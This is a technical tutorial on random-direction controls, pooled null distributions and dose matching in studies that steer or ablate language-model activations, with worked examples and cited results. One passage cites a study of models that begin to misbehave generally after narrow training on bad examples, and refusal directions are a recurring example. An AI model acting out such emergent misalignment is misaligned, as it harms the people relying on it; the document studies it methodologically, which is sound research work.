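# Random-direction controls and pooled null distributions in studies that intervene on a model's activations

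## Why an intervention on activations needs a control

A large language model turns text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. Researchers often suspect that a particular pattern in the intermediate numbers, called activations, governs a particular behaviour, such as refusing a request. To test this, they add or delete the pattern while the model runs and measure how the behaviour changes. A random-direction control repeats the same intervention with a pattern picked at random. If random patterns change the behaviour about as much as the suspected one does, the experiment gives no reason to think the suspected pattern is special. Many studies turn this comparison into a p-value, and some first pool the random results from several layers. Both steps rest on assumptions that can fail without any visible sign in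 the results.

### The residual stream and its directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keep a vector of d numbers for each token. Each of a transformer's L layers computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and h is its value at one layer and one token. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports steering experiments on four models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has L = 32 layers and d = 4,096.

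A direction is a vector of length one in this d-dimensional space. Directions interest researchers because of a widely held hypothesis that models represent features of the text linearly. Under this hypothesis, a feature such as anger has a direction v, and the amount of anger in h is the dot product h·v, the sum of the products of matching entries.

The usual way to find such a v is to subtract averages, a method that *Selective Steering* (2026) calls the most established one. A researcher collects one set of prompts in which the feature is present and another in which it is absent, runs the model on both, and records h at a chosen layer, often at the last token of the prompt. With μ₊ and μ₋ as the two average vectors, the target direction is

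v = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖,

where the division by the length ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ makes v a unit vector. Whatever else differs between the two sets of prompts also ends up in v. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, dealt with this by writing pairs that share a template. For ambiguous questions, one member of a pair asks when the 2006 film *Casino Royale* came out and the other leaves out the year. They computed each direction from 64 such pairs, and these directions moved the model's behaviour further than directions from two unrelated collections of prompts did.

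The other common source of a direction is a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from h whether the feature is present. Its weights define the direction. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, trained one on Llama-3.3-70B to predict whether the model would answer a mildly awkward request or sidestep it by asking for clarification. With 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples, the probe could fit its training data perfectly even if no signal existed, so only its accuracy on held-out prompts was informative. That accuracy reached 0.87, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A successful probe shows that h contains the information, but not that the model uses it. Researchers intervene on the activations to test whether it does.

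### Adding a direction and removing it

Activation addition, also known as steering, adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream:

h' = h + cv.

The number c sets the strength, and a negative c pushes the other way. Directional ablation removes the part of h that lies along the direction:

h' = h − (h·v)v.

Take a residual stream with only three dimensions, with h = (2, 1, 6) and v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The vector v has length one, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The dot product is h·v = 1.2 + 0 + 4.8 = 6. Addition with c = 5 gives

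h' = (2, 1, 6) + 5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (5, 1, 10),

and the reading along v rises from 6 to 11. Ablation gives

h' = (2, 1, 6) − 6 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (−1.6, 1, 1.2),

and the reading along v is now −0.96 + 0.96 = 0. The middle entry, to which v does not contribute, stays at 1 in both cases.

In a real model, the researcher also has to choose where to intervene. Researchers commonly add a direction at one layer. If they ablate it at only one layer, later layers can write the same component back, so Jalal-Kamali removed a direction found at layer 40 from all 80 layers. Researchers use addition to test whether more of v produces the behaviour, and ablation to test whether the behaviour weakens without v. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that this ablation test is not enough to establish whether the model needs the information.

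### What a change in behaviour leaves open

The effect of an intervention is the change in some behavioural score between the run without it and the run with it. The effect was large in Jalal-Kamali's steering experiment. On 50 test prompts, the model sidestepped 40% of requests without steering, none at c = −12 and 86% at c = +12, with a steady rise in between. These results alone don't show that v carries the behaviour. The typical length of the residual stream at that layer was 12.1, so the strongest pushes were about as long as the vector they altered, and a change that large might affect the score whatever its direction. The steady rise doesn't show it either, because any direction whose effect on the score is roughly linear will raise it with one sign and lower it with the other.

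An intervention on a feature may change a model's behavior simply because it disturbs the activations. The layers after the intervention receive vectors unlike any that occurred in training, and the model may then refuse less, or choose more randomly between two answers, for reasons unrelated to the feature. Itai and colleagues found that steering in the early layers often made the output collapse, for example into repeated tokens, and they left those layers out of their analysis.

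The size of an intervention also matters. Raj measured how well steered models predicted ordinary encyclopaedia text, a task unrelated to the behaviours under study. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts worse, rose by 6.6% on average, and the increase tended to be larger when the added vector was longer relative to the residual stream (a rank correlation of 0.82). A longer vector is therefore likely to change more things, including the score the researcher is measuring.

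Ablation may also hurt a model's performance simply because it removes a direction, regardless of which one. This is a serious concern when a study deletes many directions together. In Jiang's small models (d = 128), deleting more than 32 random directions noticeably hurt performance on one of the tasks. A single random direction out of several thousand usually carries very little of h, so deleting it does little harm.

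Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, add two more possible explanations: an artefact of how the direction was built, and a general tendency to oppose the user that happens to look like the intended behaviour. A random control cannot exclude either of these, because it tests only whether the direction does more than an arbitrary direction of the same size.

To answer it, the researcher replaces v with a random unit vector u and changes nothing else. In the three-dimensional example, u might be (0, 1, 0). Addition with c = 5 then gives (2, 6, 6), which moves the activation as far as addition along v did. Ablation gives (2, 0, 6), which removes a component of length 1, whereas ablating v removed a component of length 6. Matching the size of the intervention is therefore easy for addition but takes more thought for ablation.

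Jalal-Kamali ran this control for the ablation, though not for the steering. The experiment used two halves of the prompts in turn, 50 for finding the direction and 50 for testing it. The numbers of sidestepped requests were:

| Test half | No intervention | Target direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Second | 23 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

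The random ablation altered the wording of 42 of the 50 responses in the first half and 44 in the second, so it did affect the model, but the behaviour stayed almost the same. This is much better evidence than a control that changed nothing.

Some studies use a different kind of control. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes ablating a direction that had failed the study's own entry check, on the reasoning that if ablating even a rejected direction changed the model's behaviour, the intervention must be disturbing the model in a generic way.

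### From ten controls to a p-value

One random direction gives only one measurement, and another draw might have given a quite different one. Averaging over several draws does not solve this problem. If every direction is equally likely, u and −u are equally likely, and when their effects are roughly opposite, the average is near zero however large the individual effects are. Raj drew 20 random directions at each of 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and strength. The target directions raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while the averages for the random directions lay between −0.001 and 0.004 in the four models. Comparing each target direction with the spread of its own 20 controls is more informative. The target's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of those controls in 91% to 100% of the combinations, depending on the model.

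Hypothesis testing makes the comparison with the spread exact. The null hypothesis, which the researcher hopes to reject, is that v is just another draw from the rule that produced the controls. The null distribution is the spread of the controls' effects. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of an effect at least as extreme as v's.

Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 test prompts, and 52 after a researcher adds v. The effect is +12. The researcher then adds ten random directions of the same length, one at a time, and obtains these effects:

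−6, −4, −3, −1, 0, +1, +2, +3, +5, +8.

No control reaches +12, so the target ranks first of eleven. If v were just another random draw, each of the eleven directions would have had the same chance of coming first, and the probability that the target did so is 1/11, or about 0.09. Now suppose the effect of v had been +4. Four extra refusals in a hundred might look like a small success, but two of the ten controls did better. The target would rank third, and a random draw lands in the top three of eleven with probability 3/11, about 0.27. (The researcher has decided beforehand that only increases count. The general formula follows the same counting.)

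Converting a rank to a probability requires exchangeability, which means that if the target were nothing special, swapping it with any control would leave the joint distribution of the effects unchanged. Under this null hypothesis, someone given the eleven effects without labels could not pick out the target's better than chance. The effects need not be independent or normally distributed, but the target and controls must be treated equally. A researcher who tries v at thirty layers, keeps the layer where it works best and then runs the controls only at that layer gives v thirty chances and each control one, so v would tend to rank high even if it were nothing special.

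Because the p-value relies on exchangeability, its meaning also depends on how the controls were generated. A direction computed from a model's real activations reflects how those activations vary, unlike a vector drawn uniformly from the whole space. With such vectors as controls, a small p-value lets us reject only the hypothesis that v is an arbitrary direction, which is a useful but modest result. Luo and colleagues therefore want studies to report exchangeability as an assumption, since calculating ranks cannot establish it.

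### Early uses of the control

Random directions entered this literature by way of ablation. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, asked whether BERT, an early language model that fills in words in a sentence, uses grammatical information that probes can read from it. They trained a probe for a property, removed the directions it used, trained another on what was left, and continued until no probe did better than always naming the commonest label. They recognised that any modification of the activations might lower performance, and so they also removed an equal number of random directions. Their rule was that if the random removal did as much harm as the targeted one, or more, there was no evidence that the model used the property. BERT's accuracy at predicting words, about 94% before any removal, changed as follows:

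| Property | Directions removed | Accuracy without the property (%) | Accuracy without random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named entities | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

In the first row, removing 738 random directions lowers accuracy by almost the same amount as removing the 738 linked to grammatical dependencies. Either removal takes out nearly all of the 768 directions in this version of BERT. Without the control, the fall from 94% to 7% would seem to prove that BERT depends heavily on grammatical dependencies. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the test with the words hidden from the model, as they are during BERT's training, both removals left an accuracy of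 4.67%. The evidence that BERT uses coarse parts of speech is far stronger, with a gap of 28 points between the two removals. Each comparison in the table has only one figure for the random removal, not a spread of random results from which to compute a p-value.

A later re-examination, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), found that in two of its three cases, removing random directions hurt the main task more than the original targeted method did. This did not happen with either of the more precise removal methods.

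In an early example of a control for adding vectors, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, steered GPT-2-XL with an "anger vector", the difference between its activations for the words "Anger" and "Calm". They drew a random vector from a normal distribution, scaled it to the anger vector's length at each token position, and added it at the same place. The completions changed little in character. The anger vector visibly worked at ten times that length, and at that strength the random vector noticeably shifted the output but left it about as coherent as before. They also compared the model's next-token probabilities across dozens of prompts and found that the random vector changed them more than the anger vector did. They took this as a sign that the anger vector's effects were more targeted. It also means that two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by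 different amounts.

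## Drawing random directions and making them orthogonal

Like Turner and colleagues, Itai and colleagues and Luo and colleagues drew their random vectors from a normal distribution. For a target v of length one, the procedure takes a few lines of code:

1. Draw d independent numbers from the standard normal (Gaussian) distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, and arrange them in a vector g.
2. Subtract the part of g that lies along v: g' = g − (g·v)v.
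3. Divide by the length: u = g' / ‖g'‖.
4. Repeat until there are K controls. To make the controls orthogonal (at right angles) to one another as well, subtract from each new g' its projections on the earlier controls before rescaling.

Take v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) again, and suppose the draw is g = (2, 1, 1). Then g·v = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and

g' = (2, 1, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (0.8, 1, −0.6).

This vector has length √2, so u is about (0.57, 0.71, −0.42), and its dot product with v is zero.

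Subtracting the projections one control at a time is called Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation. The method is mathematically correct, but Mezzadri, in *How to generate random matrices from the classical compact groups*, warns that it is numerically unstable and recommends the QR decomposition, which standard linear algebra libraries provide. QR factors a matrix into Q, whose columns are orthogonal unit vectors, and R, which has zeros below its diagonal. A researcher puts v in the first column of the matrix and K Gaussian vectors in the others, then uses the matching K columns of Q as the controls.

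The QR decomposition determines each column of Q only up to its sign, and library routines set the sign by a rule that depends on the numbers drawn. In the usual implementation, a single Gaussian column always comes back with a negative first entry, so half of all directions never occur. Multiplying each column of Q by the sign of the matching diagonal entry of R removes this bias. *Sampling the eigenvalues of random orthogonal and unitary matrices* (2020) credits Birkhoff and Gulati with observing that a square Gaussian matrix treated this way yields a uniformly random orthogonal matrix. The sign doesn't affect ablation, because removing u and removing −u are the same operation, but it matters when the researcher adds u to the residual stream.

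### Why the numbers should be Gaussian

The probability density of g is a product of d factors, each proportional to exp(−gᵢ²/2), so it is proportional to exp(−‖g‖²/2) and depends only on the length of g, not its direction. This makes g isotropic, meaning that every direction is equally likely. Vaswani, in *High Dim Prob & Lin Alg for ML*, notes that the length and direction of g are also independent, so rescaling to unit length does not favour any direction. Subtracting the projection on v leaves a Gaussian vector in the remaining d − 1 dimensions, so u is uniform among the directions orthogonal to v.

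Drawing each coordinate uniformly between −1 and 1 does not make all directions equally likely. In two dimensions, such draws fill a square, which extends √2 times as far along its diagonals as along its axes. The area of a thin wedge grows with the square of its length, so a direction near a diagonal is twice as likely as one near an axis. In three dimensions, it is 5.2 times as likely. Discarding the points outside the largest ball that fits in the cube would make the directions uniform, but in ten dimensions only about one draw in 400 would remain.

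Mistakenly drawing the entries from a uniform distribution instead of a Gaussian does limited harm in a wide model, because the directions still point all over the space. However, they have no large individual entries. With d = 4,096, the largest entry of a Gaussian draw is typically almost four times the root-mean-square entry, while the largest entry of a uniform draw is at most about 1.7 times the root-mean-square entry. This could matter if a few coordinates of the residual stream have an unusually large influence on the model.

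Drawing each coordinate uniformly between 0 and 1 is much worse. All the entries are then positive, and any two directions drawn this way have a cosine of about 0.75, so K controls provide little more information than one. The mistake is easy to make because in NumPy and PyTorch the uniform function is `rand` and the Gaussian one is `randn`.

### Random directions are already nearly orthogonal

The cosine of the angle between two unit vectors is their dot product. For a random u and a fixed v, we can find its typical size by rotating the coordinates so that v = (1, 0, …, 0). The rotation doesn't change the distribution of u, and it makes the cosine equal to u₁, the first entry of u. The squares of the d entries of u add up to one and all have the same average, so the average of u₁² is 1/d. The typical (root-mean-square) cosine is therefore 1/√d, and positive and negative values are equally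 likely.

| Number of dimensions | Where it occurs | Typical cosine | 95% of cosines lie within | Typical departure from 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | A subspace of eight components | 0.354 | ±0.67 | 21° |
| 128 | Jiang's small models | 0.088 | ±0.17 | 5.1° |
| 768 | BERT | 0.036 | ±0.071 | 2.1° |
| 4,096 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.016 | ±0.031 | 0.9° |
| 5,120 | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.014 | ±0.027 | 0.8° |

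Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the full distribution of the angle θ between two random directions. Its density is proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2), which is flat in two dimensions and peaks more narrowly at 90° as d grows. They also give a result for the closest pair in a large set. For 100 random directions with d = 4,096, it puts the largest cosine among the 4,950 pairs at about 0.06.

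Measurements in real models match the expected spread of 1/√d. Itai and colleagues did not orthogonalise their random directions, and in a model with d = 2,560, where 1/√d is 0.0198, they found cosines with the target of about 0 ± 0.02. The value of 1/√d also helps in judging whether two learned directions agree. Jalal-Kamali found directions on two separate halves of the prompts, and their cosine was 0.82, compared with 0.01 for the random control, in a model where 1/√d is 0.011.

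A random direction in d dimensions captures, on average, 1/d of the activations' total variance, however unevenly that variance is spread. Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, drew 500 random directions in each of five models and found average shares between 0.049% and 0.259%. For comparison, 1/d is 0.049% for the widest model, which has 2,048 dimensions, and 0.260% for the narrowest, which has 384.

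Some of the large ratios reported between the effects of concept directions and random directions mostly reflect the width of the models. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports ablating a concept's direction in 472 combinations of concept and model, with ten random unit vectors as controls in each, and measuring how well the activations still separated texts with the concept from texts without it. Ablating the concept direction reduced the separation by 66.3% on average, 2,552 times the median reduction for a random direction. But the random reductions were at the chance level of 1/d, where d is the model's width, so a 66.3% reduction gives a ratio of about 0.663d, which is in the thousands for any model several thousand dimensions wide. The 66.3% is therefore more informative than the ratio.

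### When orthogonalising makes a difference

With d = 4,096, subtracting a random vector's projection on v typically rotates the vector by less than one degree and removes 1/4,096 of its squared length. Suppose that adding v produces 12 extra refusals and that any vector's effect is proportional to its component along v. A typical control that has not been orthogonalised would then produce 1.6% of that effect, or 0.2 of a refusal. Sampling noise in the score is far larger, so orthogonalising is harmless but makes no practical difference in a model of this width.

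Making the controls orthogonal to v matters more in a small model. With d = 128, one control in twenty has a cosine with v beyond ±0.17. That overlap would add at least two of v's 12 refusals to the control's effect, or subtract at least two if the cosine is negative. This widens the spread of the controls' effects and makes a real effect of v harder to detect.

Low-dimensional subspaces raise the problem in its sharpest form, even inside a wide model. Luo and colleagues drew one set of controls from the top eight principal components, the eight orthogonal directions along which the activations vary most. With U the matrix whose columns are these components and a a vector of eight Gaussian numbers, each control is

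u = Ua / ‖Ua‖.

The control u has as many entries as the residual stream but can vary in only eight dimensions, so two such controls have a typical cosine of 0.35. If a share s of v's squared length lies inside this eight-dimensional subspace, the typical cosine between u and v is √(s/8), or 0.25 when s is one half.

To remove this overlap, the researcher should compute b = Uᵀv, the coordinates of v within the subspace, and make a orthogonal to b before forming u. Subtracting a multiple of v from u instead would push u out of the subspace unless v lies inside it. Making the controls orthogonal to one another as well leaves room for only seven, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/8, a limit that does not apply to independent draws.

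Whether to remove the overlap depends on the hypothesis. Leaving it in compares v with an arbitrary direction in the subspace, while removing it compares v with only the directions in the subspace orthogonal to v. Controls built from the data in other ways, such as from relabelled examples, can also overlap with v by far more than 1/√d, so researchers need to measure their cosines with v.

### Are the target and its controls exchangeable?

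Suppose v were a uniformly random direction. If the researcher draws the K controls independently, without orthogonalising any of them, then v and the controls are K + 1 independent draws from the same distribution. They are therefore exactly exchangeable, meaning that swapping any two leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

It also holds exactly if every control is orthogonal to v and to every other control. The K + 1 vectors then form a random orthonormal frame, a set of mutually perpendicular unit vectors in which every orientation is equally likely. Mezzadri defines the uniform distribution on orthogonal matrices, whose columns form such frames, as the one that stays unchanged under multiplication by any fixed orthogonal matrix. Swapping two columns is one such multiplication, so the swapped frame is as probable as the original. The effects have the same symmetry whatever the model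 does with the vectors, even if it is nonlinear or d is small.

Following only steps 1 to 3 for each control produces controls that are orthogonal to v but not to one another. The K + 1 vectors are then only approximately exchangeable, because someone who received them without labels could identify v as the only one at exactly 90° to all the rest.

A simple case shows the size of the error. Suppose the effect of ablating a direction is proportional to the square of some fixed vector's component along it. These squares add up to a constant over a complete set of d orthogonal directions, so the effects of any two orthogonal directions have a correlation of −1/(d−1). The target has this correlation with each control, while the controls have almost none with one another. The correlation is −0.0002 when d = 4,096, too small to affect any p-value a study could report, but it is −0.14 when d = 8.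 Orthogonalising all the directions, including the target, or none of them avoids this mismatch.

The target and random directions must also be measured in the same way. Itai and colleagues averaged three sets of responses for each target direction but generated only one set for each random direction. In a rank-based test, this difference would make the controls' effects noisier than the target's, even if the target direction v were itself drawn at random.

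The test belongs to a family called group-invariance tests, in which the null hypothesis is that a distribution stays the same under a set of transformations. *More Efficient Exact Group-Invariance Testing* (2022) treats the case where the transformations are rotations and reflections. A learned v is never a uniform draw, so the researcher knows before the experiment that this null hypothesis is false.

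The p-value estimates the fraction of all directions, measured by area on the unit sphere, whose effect is at least as large as v's. This interpretation does not require v to be random. If 4 of 499 isotropic controls have an effect at least as large as v's, the Monte Carlo p-value is (4 + 1)/500 = 0.01, so roughly 1% of all directions do too. However, that 1% may include many other directions computed from the same activations, some of them unrelated to the behaviour. Luo and colleagues describe the isotropic family as a geometric null that preserves only scale.

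### Layers, seeds and subspaces

A study that tests v at many layers can draw new controls at each layer or reuse the same K vectors throughout, since the residual stream has d dimensions at every layer. With 20 controls per layer and 32 layers, fresh draws require 640 directions, while reuse requires only 20. Itai and colleagues index their random directions by layer, which is consistent with fresh draws. Drawing new controls keeps an unlucky set at one layer from recurring at the next. Reusing them lets the researcher follow a single control through the whole model, but the control effects may then be correlated across layers.

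The design of the intervention sometimes determines whether to reuse one random direction across layers or draw a new one at each. The matching control for Jalal-Kamali's ablation at all 80 layers is a single random direction, also removed at all 80. A new direction at each layer would not be equivalent, since later layers could restore each deleted component. If the researcher instead computes a separate target direction at every layer, a reused control is exactly orthogonal to all of them only if its projection onto the space they span is removed. In a wide model, removing it again changes the control very little.

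Every study should fix its random seed in advance and publish it. Trying several seeds and keeping the one with the weakest controls invalidates the p-value. Ideally, each combination of layer and control has its own seed, so that anyone can regenerate one control without rerunning the rest. Code that resets the same seed inside the loop over layers accidentally reuses the same draws.

The control for a k-dimensional subspace should be a random subspace of the same dimension. The researcher orthonormalises a d-by-k Gaussian matrix to obtain Q and replaces the activation h with h − QQᵀh. The signs of the columns cancel in QQᵀ, so the sign correction is unnecessary here. Jiang compared each deletion with 500 random directions or subspaces from the same layer.

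*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the same construction with k of at most 4 and d = 5,120. It studies models that begin to misbehave generally after training on a narrow set of bad examples. On average, a random subspace contains k/d of the squared length of any fixed vector, which is at most 0.08% here. This fraction is also the overlap expected by chance between two subspaces. Subspaces extracted from different subject areas overlapped by 0.513, which is 657 times the chance level of 0.00078.

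That study drew one random subspace and used it in three training runs with different seeds. The runs show how much the result varies across training seeds but not across random subspaces, so the paper counts the control as a single draw from the null distribution.

Replacing only part of a target subspace with random directions tests something different from replacing all of it. *Angular Steering* (2025) introduces a method that rotates activations within a plane, and tests it on planes spanned by two random directions and on planes spanned by the refusal direction and one random direction. With the mixed plane, most models steered noticeably worse, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still steered reliably. Because the mixed plane contains the refusal direction, it tests the choice of the second direction, and only fully random planes can provide a null distribution for the whole plane.

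## Matching the size of the intervention

The strength with which an intervention disturbs the model, or its dose, depends on the direction of the unit vector, the coefficient c, the activation h, and how sensitive the later layers are to that direction. If the controls have a smaller dose than the target, they will usually have smaller effects too, so the target will look special even if it is not.

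### Equal length for added vectors

If u and v are unit vectors, cu and cv have the same length. Researchers who add a multiple of the raw difference μ₊ − μ₋, without scaling it to length one, need to rescale each control to the length of that difference.

Rounding can disturb the match slightly, because models usually store activations as 16-bit numbers. Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, took unusual care over this. The study tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct represents an operation, such as "next" or "previous", in a form that carries over from one set of symbols to another. For a given number, Shan subtracted the activation for the "next" question from the activation for the "previous" question, then added the difference while the model computed which letter comes after i. If the operation carries over, the model's answer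 should shift from j towards h.

Each difference had 32 random controls. Shan stored the length of every vector as a 16-bit number and required each control's number to match the real difference's exactly. The format keeps 11 significant binary digits, so the lengths agreed to about one part in a thousand. If any control failed this check, Shan rejected the whole set of measurements.

One of the 36 combinations of wording, symbols and operations passed the study's tests on both halves of the data. In that combination, the real difference moved the model 55% of the way to the preference it shows when asked the other question directly. The random vectors averaged about 3%, so vector length does not explain the result. A looser match in length would have worked as well, since changing a vector's length by a thousandth should barely alter its effect. Shan also added a difference of the same length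 computed from the wrong pair of operations, and it moved the model 29% of the way. Vectors of equal length can therefore differ more than eightfold in average effect.

### Length relative to the activation

To compare strengths between layers, a researcher has to take the length of h into account, because it usually grows as the activation passes through the model. Raj divides the length of the added vector by r, the average length of the unsteered residual stream at that layer:

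η = |c| / r.

An η of 0.2 means that the added vector is a fifth as long as a typical activation.

Setting η to one would be far too strong in most cases. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a vision-language model with directions for emotions such as fear, reports activations of length 244 to 391 at three layers, while the differences between average activations were only 33 to 59 long. Those differences correspond to an η of roughly 0.15, so a vector with η set to one would have been about seven times as long as they were.

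The same η can disturb a model by different amounts at different layers. In one of the models in *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the steering coefficients were scaled by the length of the activations, which was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. The same coefficient therefore produced a push about 2.5 times as large at layer 24, and the output became incoherent there, although the push was no larger relative to the activations. Raj steered one behaviour while measuring another, with η fixed at 0.20, at seven depths in each of four models. The average change was about 0.036 at 42% of the model's depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths. The controls for a target should therefore come from the same layer as the target, even when other layers use the same η.

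Adding a vector also changes the angle and length of h. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two in seven models. Probes given only the direction of h recognised concepts about as well as probes given h itself, while probes given only its length did little better than guessing. Length still affected text quality. Under strong steering, allowing a modest increase in length reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 compared with holding length fixed.

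Suppose ‖h‖ = 100 and c = 30, and v has a cosine of 0.3 with h. Adding cv turns h by 14.7° and lengthens it to 113. A random control, nearly orthogonal to h, turns it by 16.7° and lengthens it to 104. A researcher could match the angles by choosing c separately for each token, but the difference is small here, and the control turns h slightly more. For addition at moderate strengths, a more serious problem is that the later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others.

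### Why ablation gives unequal doses

Ablation has no coefficient. It removes the vector (h·v)v, whose length is

|h·v| = ‖h‖ |cos θ|,

where θ is the angle between h and v. Two unit vectors can therefore remove very different amounts. The typical cosine between h and a random u is 1/√d, so a random ablation typically removes a component of length ‖h‖/√d. With d = 4,096 and ‖h‖ = 100, it compares as follows with a target direction that has a cosine of 0.3 with h:

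| Direction | Length removed | Share of squared length removed | Angle by which h turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.6 | 0.024% | 0.9° |
| Target, cosine 0.3 | 30 | 9% | 17.5° |

The intervention removes 19 times as much along the target direction as along the control direction. Drawing more controls barely helps, because the largest removal among 1,000 random directions would typically be only about 5.

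This mismatch is easy to overlook because the control and the target ablation look identical in code. Jalal-Kamali describes the random direction in the ablation experiment as having equal norm. This is true of the two unit vectors but not of the components that ablation removes. In that model, d = 8,192 and activations at layer 40 have a typical length of 12.1, so ablating a random direction there removes a component of length about 0.13. The control changed the wording of most responses, but that does not make the two interventions equal in size.

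*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* acknowledges the same limitation. Its random subspace matched the target subspace in layers and number of dimensions, but carried a much smaller share of the residual stream. The comparison therefore could not show whether the target subspace matters in particular or whether any subspace the model uses heavily would matter as much.

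### Matching what an ablation removes

One remedy is to select random directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the target. Jiang measured this energy as the variance of h·u over the data, drew 10,000 random candidates for each probe direction, and kept the 200 whose energy was closest to the probe direction's. The intended tolerance was 20%. The average loss of accuracy, over four training runs, was:

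| Task and model | Probe direction removed (%) | Energy-matched directions removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba | 19.16 | 0.0003 |
| Parity, transformer | 32.33 | −0.0002 |
| Bracket depth, Mamba | 69.04 | 0.0034 |
| Bracket depth, transformer | 64.45 | 0.0001 |

Parity here means tracking whether a string has contained an odd or even number of ones so far, and Mamba is an alternative to the transformer. Across all 32 combinations that Jiang examined, the energy-matched controls removed at most 0.004 of the accuracy above chance. The results make it unlikely that deleting any direction with this much variance would do the same damage.

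One weakness of matching directions by variance is that variance doesn't reflect the average projection, which ablation also removes. Suppose h·v stays close to 30, with a standard deviation of 3, while h·u varies around zero with the same standard deviation. The variances are equal, but ablating v removes about 30 from every activation and ablating u removes about 3. Matching the average of (h·u)² to that of (h·v)² would avoid this.

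High-energy directions are also rare among isotropic draws. Even if all the variance lay along a single axis, only about one random direction in 600 would carry at least ten times the average energy, and fewer than one in 100,000 would carry at least twenty times. Jiang reports that most probe directions carried tens of times the energy of a random one. If the candidates were isotropic, a pool of 10,000 could hardly have contained 200 close matches for such a direction. Jiang widened the band whenever too few candidates qualified, so some controls probably had much less energy than the 20% tolerance suggests.

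Ablating the target direction can also be too small an intervention. In a pretrained Mamba model on the parity task, the probe direction carried no more energy than a random one, and ablating it reduced accuracy by only 0.02%. The energy was low because converting the probe's weights back to the original scale of the activations had emphasized coordinates that hardly vary. Jiang treats an ablation as uninterpretable if the target has less than three times the energy of a random direction. This check takes almost no compute because it needs only stored activations.

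Another remedy is to subtract the same length along u as the ablation removes along v:

h' = h − (h·v)u.

This matches the length removed exactly at every token and needs no search. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used such a control to test whether models trained on images as well as text rely on a visual direction when they reason about space in words. It measured the accuracy lost on spatial tasks minus the accuracy lost on symbolic ones. In Chameleon-7B, this difference was 15.2 points when the visual direction was ablated. Across 20 controls that removed the same length, it averaged −1.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.6, and no control reached 15.2. Differences in the length removed therefore do not explain the result.

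However, this control no longer performs an ablation. With ‖h‖ = 100 and h·v = 30, the reading along u goes from about ±1.6 to about −30, a value the model would almost never produce on its own. The activation's norm also grows to about 104, whereas ablating v shrinks it to 95. The control may therefore be more disruptive than ablating v for reasons unrelated to the size of the intervention. This makes it a demanding test, and the result is ambiguous if ablating v has the smaller effect. The control also writes h·v into the direction u, where later layers could in principle still read it.

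### Matching the change in output

Later layers amplify some directions and largely ignore others, so equal lengths may change the output by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues matched the change in output instead. They measured it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If p(y) is the probability of the next token y without steering and p_c(y) its probability with steering, the off-target divergence is

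κ = average over neutral prompts of Σ p(y) log [p(y) / p_c(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. The neutral prompts have nothing to do with the behaviour under study. For each direction, target or control, Luo and colleagues searched for the coefficient c that put κ between 0.09 and 0.11.

To show why equal length does not achieve this, we expand κ in powers of c, writing g(y) for the gradient of log p(y) with respect to h.

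1. At c = 0, the two distributions are the same, so κ = 0.
2. The first-order term is −c Σ p(y) g(y)·v. Since p(y) g(y) is the gradient of p(y), and the probabilities always sum to one, this term is zero too.
3. The second-order term is the first that survives. It gives κ ≈ ½c² vᵀFv, where F is the average over prompts of Σ p(y) g(y)g(y)ᵀ.

The matrix F is the local Fisher information, which describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to small movements of h. The quantity vᵀFv is the average squared rate at which the log-probabilities change along v. *FishBack* (2026) uses the same kind of expansion to design steering vectors. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) interprets the leading term as half the variance of the changes in the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. If a push raises every logit equally, the variance is zero and the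 probabilities stay the same.

For a behavioural score s with gradient ∇s, a small push changes the score by Δs ≈ c(v·∇s). Solving the approximation for c and substituting it gives

Δs ≈ √(2κ) × (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv).

When κ is fixed, only the fraction on the right can differ between directions. This fraction measures how much the behaviour changes for a given disturbance of unrelated output, which is the quantity required to test specificity. If the length is fixed instead, both vᵀFv and the disturbance can still vary between directions.

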